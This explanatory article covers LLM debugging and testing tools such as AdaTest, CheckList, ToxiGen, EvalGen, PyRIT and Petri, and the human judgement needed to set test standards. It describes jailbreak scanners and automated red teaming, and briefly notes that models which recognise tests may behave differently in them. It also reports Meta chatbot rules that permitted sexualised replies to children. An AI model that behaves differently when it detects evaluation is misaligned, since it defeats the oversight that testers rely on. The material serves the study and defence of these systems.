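# Debugging tools for large language models: what they do, the human judgement they need, and whether they reduce risk

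## What the tools do and what is claimed for them

Debugging tools for large language models are programs that help developers find, grade or fix a model's failures, before or after release. A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of writing to predict what comes next in a text. Companies build chatbots, translators and customer-service agents on top of these models. Nobody writes down the rules by which a model answers, so developers have to try a product out to learn how it will behave. When Microsoft announced AdaTest, an early debugging tool, in 2022, its researchers led with an embarrassing error by a commercial system, which had translated the Portuguese for "I don't recommend this dish" as "I highly recommend this dish".

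### Models and tests

The early tools mostly tested classifiers. A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. In sentiment analysis, which companies run on product reviews and customer feedback, the labels are usually positive, neutral and negative. "This was a good flight" should come out positive. "I am a racial minority" states a fact about the speaker and complains of nothing, so it should not come out negative. It did, when Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, tried it on Microsoft's own commercial classifier. (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds such systems.)

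The sentence and the expectation "not negative" together make a test. Ribeiro and Lundberg write it as f("I am a racial minority") ≠ negative, where f is the target model, the one under test. A tester can instead expect a single correct label, or expect the output to stay the same when the input changes in a way that should not matter, such as swapping one city for another in a complaint about an airline. For a model that writes text, the tester can expect the whole output to have some property. For example, a second model should not classify the continuation of "Immigrants are" as toxic.

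A failure is an output that does not meet the expectation of a valid test, and not every suggested test is valid. AdaTest suggested "I am tired of being silenced" with the expectation "not negative", but a classifier that rates that sentence negative is right.

A bug is a group of related failures with a common cause. The classifier that rated "I am a racial minority" as negative did the same with "I am a cancer survivor" and "I am hard of hearing", which suggests a single fault. Researchers use the word more loosely than programmers do. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) found that some authors use "bug" to mean a coding error, while others mean any especially damaging or baffling mistake. They also found disagreement over "debugging", which some researchers consider finished when the cause is known and others only when it has been fixed.

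Text generators are harder to test than classifiers. For sentiment labels, the documentation of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends counting how often the model's label exactly matches the human label on 1,000 tweets. A chatbot's reply can't be checked this way because one input may have several correct answers, as *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) points out. The reply can also change from one run to the next, which Microsoft (2024) gave as a reason why testers must try the same approach several times before they can conclude anything.

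The text therefore needs a grader, which may be a person, a rule in code or another model. The grader needs a specification, a written or implicit statement of what the product should and should not do. Hardly anyone would think to write one for the sentence "I am a racial minority", but someone should write one for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines.

### The kinds of tool

Test generators write a test's inputs and often its expectations too. In AdaTest, a language model proposes tests and a person keeps the valid ones. *Bloom*, an open-source tool that Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released through Anthropic's alignment blog, takes a behaviour named by a researcher, generates scenarios in which it might appear, and measures how often and how severely it does. *AdaT²* (2026) is among the newest generators. It is for conversational agents, which talk with customers and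 can also act on their behalf, and it writes tests for the boundaries in an agent's policy. Its evaluation covers airline, retail, telecom and banking agents, and first measures how many of the generated tests are valid. AdaTest's makers had the same concern about their tool's suggestions four years earlier.

Vulnerability scanners send attacks to the target model and record which ones succeed. A typical attack is the jailbreak, a prompt worded to get a model past its refusals. Scanners automate part of red teaming, the practice of trying to make a system fail in order to learn how it fails. *garak* (2024) describes a scanner meant for security staff with no training in machine learning. PyRIT, which Microsoft released in February 2024, does more than send known prompts. It scores the target's reply and uses the score to write the next prompt. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM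 Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) compared four such programs and found that they differed in both coverage and method. Garak had more than 20 pairs of attack and evaluation, while Giskard had nine. Garak graded replies by matching strings of text, while PyRIT and Giskard used a language model.

Some larger tools also include grading software. Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, has one model hold long conversations with the target model and another score the transcripts on several dimensions, so that researchers can read the most worrying ones first. Commercial suites combine more of these functions. *AuditKIT* (2026), which itself tries to unify benchmarking and judging, cites DeepEval for evaluation and DeepTeam for red teaming, both from Confident AI, along with Arize AI's Phoenix and Braintrust.

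A fairness dashboard splits a model's error rates by group, so that a developer can see whether the mistakes fall mostly on one kind of user. An explanation tool shows which parts of the input most influenced the output. In one experiment that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe, crowd workers saw which words had weighed most in a topic classifier's decisions and marked the ones that should not have counted. The experimenters deleted those words from the training data and retrained the model, which did better on new text after each of three rounds. The evidence is old, though, and most of it concerns small models. Only two of the 15 studies in their survey used pre-trained language models, and those were BERT and RoBERTa, which are small by current standards.

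Filters are easy to confuse with these tools, but a filter runs inside the live product and blocks or flags text as it passes. Llama Guard, the example in *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), is a language model that classifies both what users type and what the chatbot answers. It can stop a bad reply from reaching a user, but it doesn't change the model that produced the reply. A debugging tool can protect users only if developers act on its findings.

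Test generators and filters are sometimes used together. Filters are models with failures of their own, and Microsoft's *(De)ToxiGen* tests them by generating statements about 13 minority groups that a given hate-speech detector is likely to misjudge. PyRIT's users can also call Microsoft's content filters to score the target's replies. This saves work, but if the product uses the same filter, the test cannot reveal what the filter misses.

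In 2020 Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed behavioural testing from software engineering. Their tool, CheckList, had developers test a language model's abilities one at a time, such as its handling of negation or place names, instead of relying on one accuracy score. Microsoft released AdaTest and (De)ToxiGen together in May 2022, and its *Using platform models responsibly* offered them as developer tools "with human-AI partnership at the center". Both used a large language model to generate text, but they mostly tested classifiers and filters. The scanners of 2024 followed once chatbots had become the product. Since 2025 attention has moved to agents. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, and its *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make them more realistic, since a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it. In March 2026 OpenAI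 (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, a maker of testing software, and build automated red teaming into its own platform for business agents. By May 2026 Anthropic had passed Petri to an independent nonprofit, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

### Two claims about the tools

People who build these tools and people who distrust them make two compatible claims: that human judgement about what counts as a problem is central to responsible deployment, and that developers easily mistake a tool for a complete safeguard when it is one step in a process.

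Microsoft's researchers describe AdaTest as a division of labour in which people supply the problem specification that the language model lacks, and the model supplies more tests than people could write. They say this makes for "more responsible AI systems". Their experiments support a narrower claim, that people found more failures per minute with AdaTest than with the alternatives and that their repairs held better. The experiments could not show whether anyone outside the laboratory benefited.

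The reason the model lacks the specification also matters, because greater skill will not always supply it. GPT-3, which wrote AdaTest's suggestions in 2022, often produced invalid tests, partly for lack of skill, and later models would probably do better. But the airline decides whether its agent may waive a fee, and a more capable model that has not been told can only make a better guess. Improved models therefore weaken the case for human judgement where it rests on skill, but not where it rests on the right to decide.

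On the second claim, critics warn that a developer may mistake a tool for a cure, and the makers have said much the same. Microsoft wrote that the filters (De)ToxiGen improves "aren't a silver bullet", and that PyRIT does not replace manual red teaming. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) draws similar lessons from a study of red teaming on 100 generative AI products, namely that automation widens coverage (how much of the important behaviour the tests reach) and that human oversight remains indispensable. Human involvement does not guarantee coverage either. *MonitrLLM* (2026) observes that red teaming follows the hypotheses that experts choose to test, and may not show how failures appear in routine work.

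"Human oversight" can mean at least three jobs, and a tool may need a person for one of them and not the others.

- **Setting the standard.** Someone decides what the product should do. In PyRIT this happens when a security professional chooses the harms to probe for and supplies the starting prompts.
- **Checking single outputs.** Someone looks at a test or a reply and says whether the verdict is right. AdaTest++, the successor to AdaTest that *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes, gave this person a "Not sure" button, which the original had lacked.
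- **Deciding on release.** Someone accepts what is left over after the fixes and puts the product into use, or refuses.

Checking outputs is the most automated part of debugging. Anthropic advises developers in its documentation to prefer many automatically graded questions to a few graded by hand, and users of Petri need to read only the transcripts that the judge model ranks worst. A company can therefore truthfully say it has a human in the loop (a person whose judgement the procedure needs to continue) even if nobody reads most of the outputs.

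The three jobs can be done by different people. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a classifier for medical records whose developers would have to ask doctors whether its reasoning makes sense. Another party can be involved at release. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguishes the provider, who puts a system on the market, from the deployer, who uses it under its own authority. Each has a decision to make, and the deployer may never have seen the tests.

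### Failure, harm and risk

A classifier that rates "I am a racial minority" as negative during development has failed, but the failure has not yet harmed anyone. It leads to harm, meaning damage to a person or group, if a company uses the classifier to sort customer comments and answers the negative ones last, because people who mention their background then wait longer for a reply. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* similarly distinguishes incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where it might. The AI Act reserves the term "serious incident" for grave outcomes, such as a death, a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, including those to which a system leads only indirectly.

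Risk looks forward. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. For a single kind of failure one can write the harm to be expected roughly as

number of uses × chance of failure per use × chance that a failure does harm × severity of the harm.

Debugging mainly affects the chance of failure. The number of uses depends on the market, and the last two terms depend on the model's surroundings, such as whether a person reviews the sorted comments or whether an agent can spend money. A developer may halve the failure rate and still face more risk if the product meanwhile reaches ten times as many people. Harm can also occur without a failure as defined above, when an output meets every expectation but those expectations were incomplete.

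Gupta and colleagues report the "frequency and severity" of a behaviour. The frequency is a share of the scenarios that Bloom generated, and does not measure how often such situations arise among real users. The phrase sounds very like the legal definition of risk, so readers could confuse the two.

Debugging follows a rough order: decide what counts as a problem, find failures, grade the outputs, fix the model and retest it, interpret the results, and decide on release. For the sentiment classifier, people first agree that it must not rate a neutral statement of identity as negative. They then collect sentences where it does and confirm that each one is a real failure. Next they retrain the model and run new tests, since a repair can introduce new faults. Finally, someone has to judge what the improved score implies for the comments that customers actually write, and someone has to sign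 off on the release.

Other accounts divide the work similarly. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes a loop in which developers turn requirements into tests and connect those tests to monitoring of the live product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts defining a system's purpose and checking that it works as specified under separate headings. In practice, developers go back and forth between defining and checking. The (De)ToxiGen researchers began with a definition of hateful speech and realized it needed more work when they could not label some of the generated statements.

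## Deciding what counts as a problem

Nobody can look for failures until someone has decided what a failure would be. The case for giving that decision to a person has four steps:

1. A test needs an expectation about the output.
2. For open language tasks, neither the data nor the model fixes that expectation.
3. Fixing it means making a value judgement about the people whom the output affects.
4. Someone accountable therefore has to make it.

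### How much the argument proves

A test needs an expectation about the output, almost by definition. Even if the test only requires the output to stay the same when the input changes, someone has to decide which changes should make no difference. For example, changing the city mentioned in a complaint should not affect the complaint's sentiment, but changing the city in a question about the weather should affect the answer.

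The claim about data and models is too strong as it stands, because many bugs are beyond dispute, and nobody needs a policy to recognise them. If a translation drops the word "not", anyone who reads both languages will call it an error. Ribeiro and Lundberg used a commercial system to translate a compliment about wontons into Chinese and back, and the result was a compliment about ghosts.

The same product will also have to translate sentences that have no single right translation. Portuguese, unlike English, has separate words for a male and a female doctor. "My wife is a doctor" needs the female form, but "The doctor will see you now" doesn't indicate the doctor's gender, so the developer has to decide whether the program should default to the male form, offer both or ask the user.

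Question answering has the same mixture. The participants who tested a GPT-3 bot for *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* had a written definition of failure as an answer that was very likely false. The bot could reply that it depended when a question had no clear answer. Participants counted "The best band is probably Radiohead" as a failure, but could not decide about the claim that the Alps are the most popular place for a skiing holiday.

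Perhaps a model could propose the standard itself. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) compares two programs that write checks for a language model's outputs. SPADE chooses its own criteria, while EvalGen first asks a person to confirm or edit them. The researchers ran both on two applications. One extracted symptoms and medications from 84 transcripts of doctor-patient calls and had to leave out personal details. The other wrote sales descriptions for 100 Amazon products.

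On the medical task, the human input made little difference. Both programs caught a third of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones, although EvalGen used three checks and SPADE five. On the product task, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad outputs with four checks, while SPADE caught 49% with nine. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones, which would be hard to accept in practice. EvalGen also used only 16 graded outputs per task, while SPADE used all of them. But the researchers both chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs used as the answer key, so the comparison favoured EvalGen. Both programs relied on GPT-4, and a newer model would probably propose better criteria.

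Under one of the product criteria, a description failed if it mentioned anything negative from the reviews, because that would hurt sales. A shopper might well prefer to know that the handle falls off, so the criterion involves a value judgement about whose interest to serve. A model could apply the rule perfectly without leaving shoppers any better informed, because the fault, if it is one, is that the rule favours the seller.

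Other criteria in the same study hardly affect anyone's interests. For example, whether a description may run to 200 words is a question of layout. The argument for an accountable person therefore applies only to the expectations in a test suite that could leave people worse off under one reasonable reading than under another. A team has to read its criteria carefully to identify them.

A sceptic can object that even deciding what counts as a problem needs a person only once, to write a specification that a model then applies to a million outputs. The objection holds only if models apply the written standard well, which is a question about grading, and if people know what they want before they have seen the outputs.

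### Standards change while people read

People who sort examples into categories often change their idea of the category as they go, which makes their labels inconsistent. Kulesza and colleagues named this "concept evolution" in 2014. AdaTest++ has a "Not Sure" button partly for this reason. The program collects the uncertain tests in a separate folder, where the tester can look at them together.

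Testers of the question-answering bot used the button for about 13% of the tests they saved, and testers of a sentiment classifier for about 3%. Only three people worked on each task, so these figures are only indicative, and the test sentences are more informative. One tester was unsure whether the classifier should rate "She is an illegal immigrant" as negative. Another case was "She is a single mother who is working to support her children", which the classifier had rated positive. Someone told the bot that two times eight is 18 and three times eight is 27, and asked what four times eight would then be. It answered 32, which is correct arithmetic but ignores the premise of the question. The researchers saw such cases as gaps in the specification, which more testing would not have closed because someone had to decide what the classifier was for.

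*Who Validates the Validators?* examines the process most closely. Nine practitioners who had built products on language models each spent up to 40 minutes using EvalGen to check a program that ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The program picked out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and described each in a sentence. The model was instructed not to extract hashtags.

While grading, five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria for kinds of bad output they had not foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. The researchers call both changes criteria drift. Two participants at first failed any output that contained an item other than a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of these two also mentioned twice that they had given a bad grade to an output that did not seem bad, to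 stay consistent with earlier grades.

Hashtags caused the most trouble. Every participant had a criterion against them, which the tool turned into a line of code that looked for the "#" character. That check worked for one participant, who accepted "Nike" as long as the symbol was gone, but not for another, who did not want Nike extracted from "#Nike" at all. Even a better model could not have told which of the two a participant meant from the wording of the criterion alone.

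The study was small, with nine participants recruited through a Twitter post. All of them used the same interface, and few had time for a second round. Their criteria might have settled with a few more hours, though the researchers doubt it, because participants changed their criteria in response to the outputs, and new outputs keep arriving. The researchers compare them to teachers who revise a marking scheme while grading essays, and to courts, which never finish interpreting a law.

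Drift does not always improve the criteria. A person who adds a criterion after seeing a new kind of error has learned something. But if someone relaxes "all" to "most" because the model keeps breaking the rule, they may have learned that the rule was too strict, or they may have got used to the model. The failure rate falls either way, so a team can tell which happened only by asking whether it would defend the new wording to someone who had never seen the outputs.

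So the sceptic is partly right. A person need not approve every output, but someone has to revisit the specification when it doesn't cover an output, and when the prompt or the model changes, since either change can produce new kinds of output.

### Who can say what a group would say

In the experiments above, most testers judged outputs as customers or engineers. Ribeiro and Lundberg studied whether people can do the harder task of judging on behalf of others.

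They recruited 24 people in the United States, half of whom described themselves as progressive and half as conservative. None had a background in programming or data science. The participants looked for harmless political statements that Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier for moderating online comments, would label toxic. Participants were to write only what they would feel was appropriate to post online. Each person wrote both left-wing and right-wing opinions, playing the part of someone who held those views when the side was not their own.

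For each side, they spent five minutes writing statements by hand while the classifier's output updated with every keystroke. They then spent ten minutes using AdaTest, which proposed statements for them to accept or reject. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

AdaTest always came second, so some of that gain must come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg used the handwritten rounds to estimate how much. Participants had already spent 15 minutes attacking the classifier when they started the second topic, and their rate by hand was at most 2.5 times their rate on the first. If practice explained that much of the tenfold gain, AdaTest would still account for a factor of four. That seems a fair way to bound the effect, but randomising the order of the tools, as they did in their study of experts, would have been better.

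Six further participants read the statements written for their own political side and said whether they could imagine posting them. They said yes twice as often when the writer held those views as when the writer was pretending to. Ribeiro and Lundberg conclude that finding testers from the groups a model could affect may be important.

Six people is a small panel to represent two political camps, and the panelists judged only whether their own side would say such things. Nobody asked conservatives whether the progressives' statements were toxic, or the reverse, and a moderation service has to satisfy both camps. Still, the study makes it hard to defend the common shortcut of having a few engineers imagine how another group would talk and testing on that.

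### Labels at scale: ToxiGen

Even a sentence that a group would recognise as its own needs a label, and a dataset can need hundreds of thousands of labels. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) described producing 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half meant to be hateful and half harmless. Microsoft released this dataset with its (De)ToxiGen tool. Over 98% of the statements contain no slurs or swearwords. Detectors of the time tended to miss hatred in polite language and to flag harmless sentences just because they mentioned a minority.

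The researchers first collected harmless sentences from blogs and news articles, and hateful ones from hate forums and Reddit. They gave some of these to GPT-3, read what it wrote and added the best results to the collection, until they had a hateful and a harmless set for each group. To make a new statement, the program drew five sentences at random from one set, listed them and left the next item blank for GPT-3 to fill in.

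For 14,174 statements the researchers added a procedure called ALICE, which steers the text towards sentences that a particular hate-speech detector will misjudge. At each step it scores the possible next words roughly as

score = 0.5 × log P(word, according to GPT-3) + 0.5 × log P(wrong label, according to the detector).

The first term keeps the sentence fluent. The second favours words that make the detector more confident in the wrong label, which is "harmless" if the five examples were hateful.

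Each sentence in the dataset takes its label from the examples GPT-3 was given. If GPT-3 was given five hateful sentences, the new one is labelled hateful, whatever GPT-3 wrote. The shortcut is understandable, because grading 274,000 sentences by hand would have been expensive, but it assumes that GPT-3 always writes the same kind of sentence as the examples.

People checked under 4% of the dataset. Three raters scored each of 792 test statements from 1 to 5 for how harmful it would be to anyone, and raters from the same pool scored 8,960 training statements. In the larger sample, they agreed with over 90% of the "harmless" labels. Of the statements labelled "hateful", they judged only 58% toxic when GPT-3 had written freely and 67% when ALICE had steered it. GPT-3 wrote about 95% of the dataset freely, so people would probably reject about four in ten of the dataset's "hateful" labels.

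The paper's abstract reports that raters labelled 94.5% of toxic examples as hate speech. These examples appear to be statements that the raters themselves had already found toxic, so the figure probably doesn't measure the accuracy of the labels.

Fifty-one people rated the statements through Amazon's crowdwork service. According to an optional survey, more than half were white, five were Black, three identified as LGBTQ+ and two as Asian. All had rated toxic language before, but many of the 13 groups can have had few members, if any, among the raters. The raters also missed some problems. For example, they rated as harmless a statement thanking the members of MGTOW, a misogynistic group, for their support, probably because they did not recognise the name.

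The most direct criticism came three years later, when Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, merged ToxiGen with four other datasets and found ToxiGen's toxicity labels "particularly noisy". They blamed this on carrying the prompt's label over to the generated text. They hired six students from different backgrounds, trained them in three rounds and had them relabel about 11,500 examples from the combined collection.

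Hartvigsen and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. They trained a classifier on the 8,960 human-rated statements, ran it over the whole dataset and released its predictions as alternative labels. Anyone who downloads ToxiGen therefore has to choose between two standards, one set by the prompts and the other by a model trained to reproduce the ratings of 51 crowdworkers.

Later users inherit that choice. In *Watching the Watchers* (2024), Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer tested four commercial moderation services on ToxiGen and three other datasets. The services missed between 36% (Google) and 64% (Microsoft) of the toxic statements in ToxiGen, but between 2% and 28% of those in Jigsaw, a collection of human-written, human-labelled comments. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that all four services struggle to detect implicit hate.

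They may be right, but if the audit used the labels from the prompts, a detector that agreed with ToxiGen's human raters every time would appear to miss between 33% and 42% of the statements labelled toxic, because the raters did not find those statements toxic. A good part of the measured failure could be due to the labels.

The opposite remedy is to keep only the clear cases. *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023) kept 1,608 statements from the human-rated sample after removing those with low toxicity scores and those on which raters disagreed. This gives cleaner labels, but testing a model on them can't show how it handles the statements people argue about.

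### Disagreement and what a failure rate measures

Researchers often summarise agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. The students whom Atil and colleagues carefully trained reached 0.56 for toxicity. ToxiGen's raters reached 0.64 on the test statements, but all three agreed on a statement's class (toxic, ambiguous or harmless) only 55% of the time. Alpha was 0.46 and 0.51 in earlier datasets.

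When two raters disagree about whether a sentence is offensive, they may have understood it equally well but hold different views of what is offensive, or one of them may have made a mistake because they were tired. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical framework for separating differences of interpretation from other causes of disagreement. The distinction matters because a team should correct mistakes but hesitate to correct opinions.

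Mistakes don't necessarily cancel out when more people vote. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) observes that human errors depend on the text, so they form patterns that a model can learn. With the MGTOW sentence, for example, if most of the pool has never heard of the group, thirty raters will give the same wrong answer as three, and their agreement will make it look correct.

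High agreement among raters does not prove that a standard is good. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) mentions an experiment in which more raters agreed on toxicity when the guideline was more generic. The vaguer wording may have let them agree without having the same thing in mind.

This is the problem of measurement validity, or whether a number measures what it is named after. The meaning of "toxicity" varies across datasets. Perspective defines it as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. ToxiGen's raters scored possible harm to anyone. Atil and colleagues counted hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. When they ran Perspective on their own test set, where just under half of the examples were toxic, it was right 50% of the time, about the same as random guessing. Some of the error is surely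 due to the classifier's weakness, but some may be because Perspective was built to detect something different from what they counted.

Even with one definition of a problem and one set of raters, a developer still has to decide how many raters must flag an output for it to count as a failure. Suppose five raters read 100 outputs of a chatbot and flag those they consider unacceptable. If 40 outputs get at least one flag, 22 get three or more, and 6 get all five, the same judgements give a failure rate of 40%, 22% or 6%, depending on the rule.

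The choice of rule can also determine whether a fix seems to have worked. Suppose the team retrains the chatbot and the same raters read 100 new outputs. At least one rater flags 30 of them, a majority flags 25, and all five flag 3. The chatbot has got worse by majority vote but improved by either of the other rules.

Each rule suits a different purpose. If an output could harm someone's health, one informed objection may be enough reason to review it. If the team is deciding what to delete from other people's posts, it may want nearly all raters to agree. Majority vote is the usual rule, but it can miss problems that only a minority of raters recognise. If two of the five raters belong to the group that an output is about, and only those two see the insult, the output passes.

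Some datasets record how raters' votes were split. In Jigsaw, the label is the share of raters who found a comment offensive. But *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) points out that the number of raters varied a great deal between comments. With three raters, a single objection gives a score of 0.33, while the same score from a large pool would mean dozens of people objected. A developer who reads such a score therefore needs to know how many people rated the comment. Similar comments also received different labels.

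### When the approved standard is the fault

So far the people setting standards have been unsure or divided, but they can also be confident and wrong. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots could say.

According to the report relayed in Superinteressante's *IA da Meta permitia conversas ‘sensuais’ com crianças e diálogos racistas*, a Meta document on acceptable chatbot replies allowed one that admired the body of a user who gave their age as eight. It prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed the chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, because the chatbot could demean people for a protected characteristic as long as it did not dehumanise them. Meta's legal and engineering departments and its ethics supervisor had approved the document. Meta confirmed that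 it was genuine, called the examples involving minors mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and said it had removed them.

A debugging tool that tested the chatbot against this document would have passed those replies, even while working correctly. More tests, a better model grader or a second human checking the verdicts would have produced the same result, because they would all have applied the same standard. To find the problem, someone would have had to question the document itself.

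Some people at Meta had apparently raised related concerns. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) describes internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit against the company. In January 2024 the head of child safety policy wrote that he did not think it advisable or defensible to market romantic AI characters under 18 to adults, and the global head of safety agreed that staff should push to block them. The state alleges that Meta, driven by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected the safety staff's recommendations. Meta replied that the state had chosen documents selectively, and that they showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. The filing includes no messages written by Zuckerberg, but it does suggest that people inside the company disagreed about the standard before the public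 knew it existed.

Meta then revised its rules and drew criticism from the other side. According to Mother Jones' *Leaked docs reveal Meta's crackdown on access to abortion info* (2026), by September 2025 Meta had banned sensual content in conversations with teenagers. The same guidelines barred the chatbot from giving them advice or opinions on sexual health, which covered puberty, contraception and consent, and from telling them where to get an abortion. Under those rules, an accurate answer about condoms counts as a failure. Some parents will think that right and others will think it dangerous, and Meta can't settle that disagreement by testing the chatbot.

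The case doesn't refute the four-step argument, but it shows that the conclusion guarantees little. Meta had human reviewers whose titles suggested accountability, and they still approved the examples. Being accountable for a standard has to mean more than signing off on it. It has to include answering to somebody, and the people most affected by Meta's document could not object to rules they had never seen.

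### Writing and revising a specification

The experience with EvalGen suggests that a team choosing criteria for the chatbot that answers questions about medicines should read some of its outputs first. Two of the nine participants graded outputs before they chose any criteria, and one of them found rules that the prompt had left out. A participant who had started with the criteria said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. A model can help draft the criteria. Eight of the nine participants were pleased with EvalGen's suggestions, though they usually deleted some and added one or two of their own.

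Each criterion then needs an example that passes and an example that fails. "No hashtags" seemed clear, but two people disagreed about how it applied to Nike. "Do not give medical advice" will cause far more trouble, since a pharmacist might accept a reply that repeats the dose on the leaflet and a lawyer might not. Grading one criterion at a time may also help. EvalGen's users gave each output a single grade, and three of them found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind and wanted to be prompted for each one. The team should also record how serious each failure would be. One participant distinguished criteria that an output may sometimes fail from those it must always pass. For example, the medicines chatbot's replies may sometimes run too long, but they must never double a child's dose.

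The team should expect many uncertain cases and sort them by cause. Sometimes the specification doesn't cover a situation, such as a question about a pet's medicine, and someone has to decide what the chatbot should do. Sometimes the question contains a false premise, and the team must decide how the chatbot should handle it. Or the graders may not know enough to judge, and the team needs a pharmacist.

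Whenever the team changes the wording of the specification, it has to grade the old outputs again, because failure rates measured against different versions can't be compared. If the team dates each version and records the reason for each change, later readers can see whether it tightened a rule because of a new danger or loosened one because the chatbot kept breaking it.

The people to ask are those who know the subject and those who bear the consequences. Pharmacists know the doses, and patients and carers know what people actually ask and how they phrase it. Ribeiro and Lundberg found that people with no technical background can test a model productively within minutes, so a lack of expertise is not a good reason to leave patients out. Their political experiment also suggests asking people to write about their own situation, because participants were worse at imagining someone else's.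 *Who Validates the Validators?* proposes also collecting grades from a product's users after release, so that the checks can be kept in line with them.

When these people disagree, the team should record each vote and who cast it. FairPrism, a dataset that builds on ToxiGen, publishes its ratings without merging them. Asking raters for their reasons will show that some disagreements are slips, which they can correct. For the others, someone has to choose a rule for counting votes, and should do so before seeing the results, or they will be strongly tempted to pick the rule that gives 6%. That person should also write down which objections they overruled and why, and show the list to someone who does not report to them. Staff objections can become public, as those of Meta's safety staff did through a lawsuit.

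## Finding failures with a person and a model

Once a team has agreed on what its product should do, it needs to find inputs that make the product fail to do it. People write such inputs slowly and try only what occurs to them. A language model can write thousands, but many will be off topic or come with the wrong expected behavior. Most of the tools described here use both a person and a model, and over the years their users have judged fewer and fewer individual tests.

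### CheckList, a guide for human testers

CheckList (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) left nearly all the thinking to people. Testers fill in a grid whose rows are abilities that most language tasks need, such as coping with typos, negation or the order of events. The columns are three kinds of test: simple examples with a known answer, changes to the input that should not change the output, and changes that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make the tweet's sentiment more positive. To produce many test sentences at once, the tester writes a template with blanks for a negation, a verb and a noun. A small language model suggests words for the blanks, and the software generates every combination.

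The researchers asked 18 people with experience in language processing to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Each had two hours, including time for instructions. A third worked unaided, a third got the list of abilities, and a third got the list and the templates. Testers rated how serious each bug was, and the researchers counted those rated at least three out of five. Unaided testers found an average of 2.2 such bugs, those with the list found 5.5, and those with both found 6.2.

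The templates raised the number of examples per test from 5 to 198, but the number of bugs found hardly changed, and the difference is within the reported margins. Most of the gain came from the list. Unaided testers tried about three abilities and the others tried seven or eight, so knowing which abilities to test seems to have mattered more than having more examples. But the researchers noticed that people without templates sometimes tested the right idea, such as negation, with too few variations to expose the bug.

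In a second study, the team behind Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier spent about five hours with CheckList. They thought of roughly 30 tests and, with the researchers' help, built about 20. They found many bugs they had not known about, although the product had already been through several rounds of customer complaints and repairs.

### AdaTest's testing loop

AdaTest hands the writing of sentences to a language model and leaves the choosing to a person. Ribeiro and Lundberg describe a loop that runs as follows:

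1. The tester opens a topic, which works like a folder, and puts a few tests in it. The target model may pass them all.
2. The program picks about seven of these tests and writes them into a prompt as a plain list.
3. GPT-3 adds one more item to the list. The program repeats this until it has between 25 and 150 proposals.
4. The program runs each proposal through the target model and sorts the results by failure score. If the test expects "not negative", the score is the probability that the classifier gives to "negative".
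5. The tester reads the top few, rejects the invalid ones, and files the rest in the topic or in a new subtopic.
6. The program draws on the newly filed tests for its next prompt, and the loop starts again.

When the program picks the seven tests, it favours those that the target model failed or nearly failed. It puts the strongest last, because a language model gives more weight to the end of a prompt. Each round therefore tends to produce sentences that are slightly harder for the target model than the last. One tester accepted a series of suggestions about disappointing meals, including one about Thai escargot that few people would have thought of themselves. The classifier gave "This is not good" a probability of 0 of being positive. It gave 0.28 to "I didn't think the pizza was any good", 0.6 to the similar sentence about escargot, and 0.94 to "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

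The researchers' main example begins with a topic called "Sensitive", which they filled with CheckList tests that had revealed no failures of this kind in commercial classifiers. The first round of suggestions exposed the failure on "I am a racial minority". They filed that sentence under a new subtopic, "Racial", and started another called "Immigration", which at first held only borderline cases. When they asked for more suggestions within "Immigration", the next round included stronger cases, such as "I am an undocumented new hire".

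The first round also included "I am tired of being silenced", which the researchers rejected because it really is negative. The sorting in step 4 puts such sentences at the top along with the real failures. If nobody removed them, they would go into the next prompt, GPT-3 would write more complaints, and the program would report more and more false failures. AdaTest's tester therefore checks a few sentences against the specification in every round.

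Tests built against one model are only a starting point for the next, so a team that reuses old tests on a new model should expect to search for failures again. When the researchers ran the same folders of tests on Google's classifier, it immediately failed tests on most topics but passed all the immigration tests. One more round of suggestions produced "I am an immigrant myself", which it rated negative. Amazon's classifier passed the enlarged immigration folder, but another round produced a test it failed, "I am a DREAMer". DREAMers are certain people who came to the United States as children without legal status.

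### How much faster the experts were

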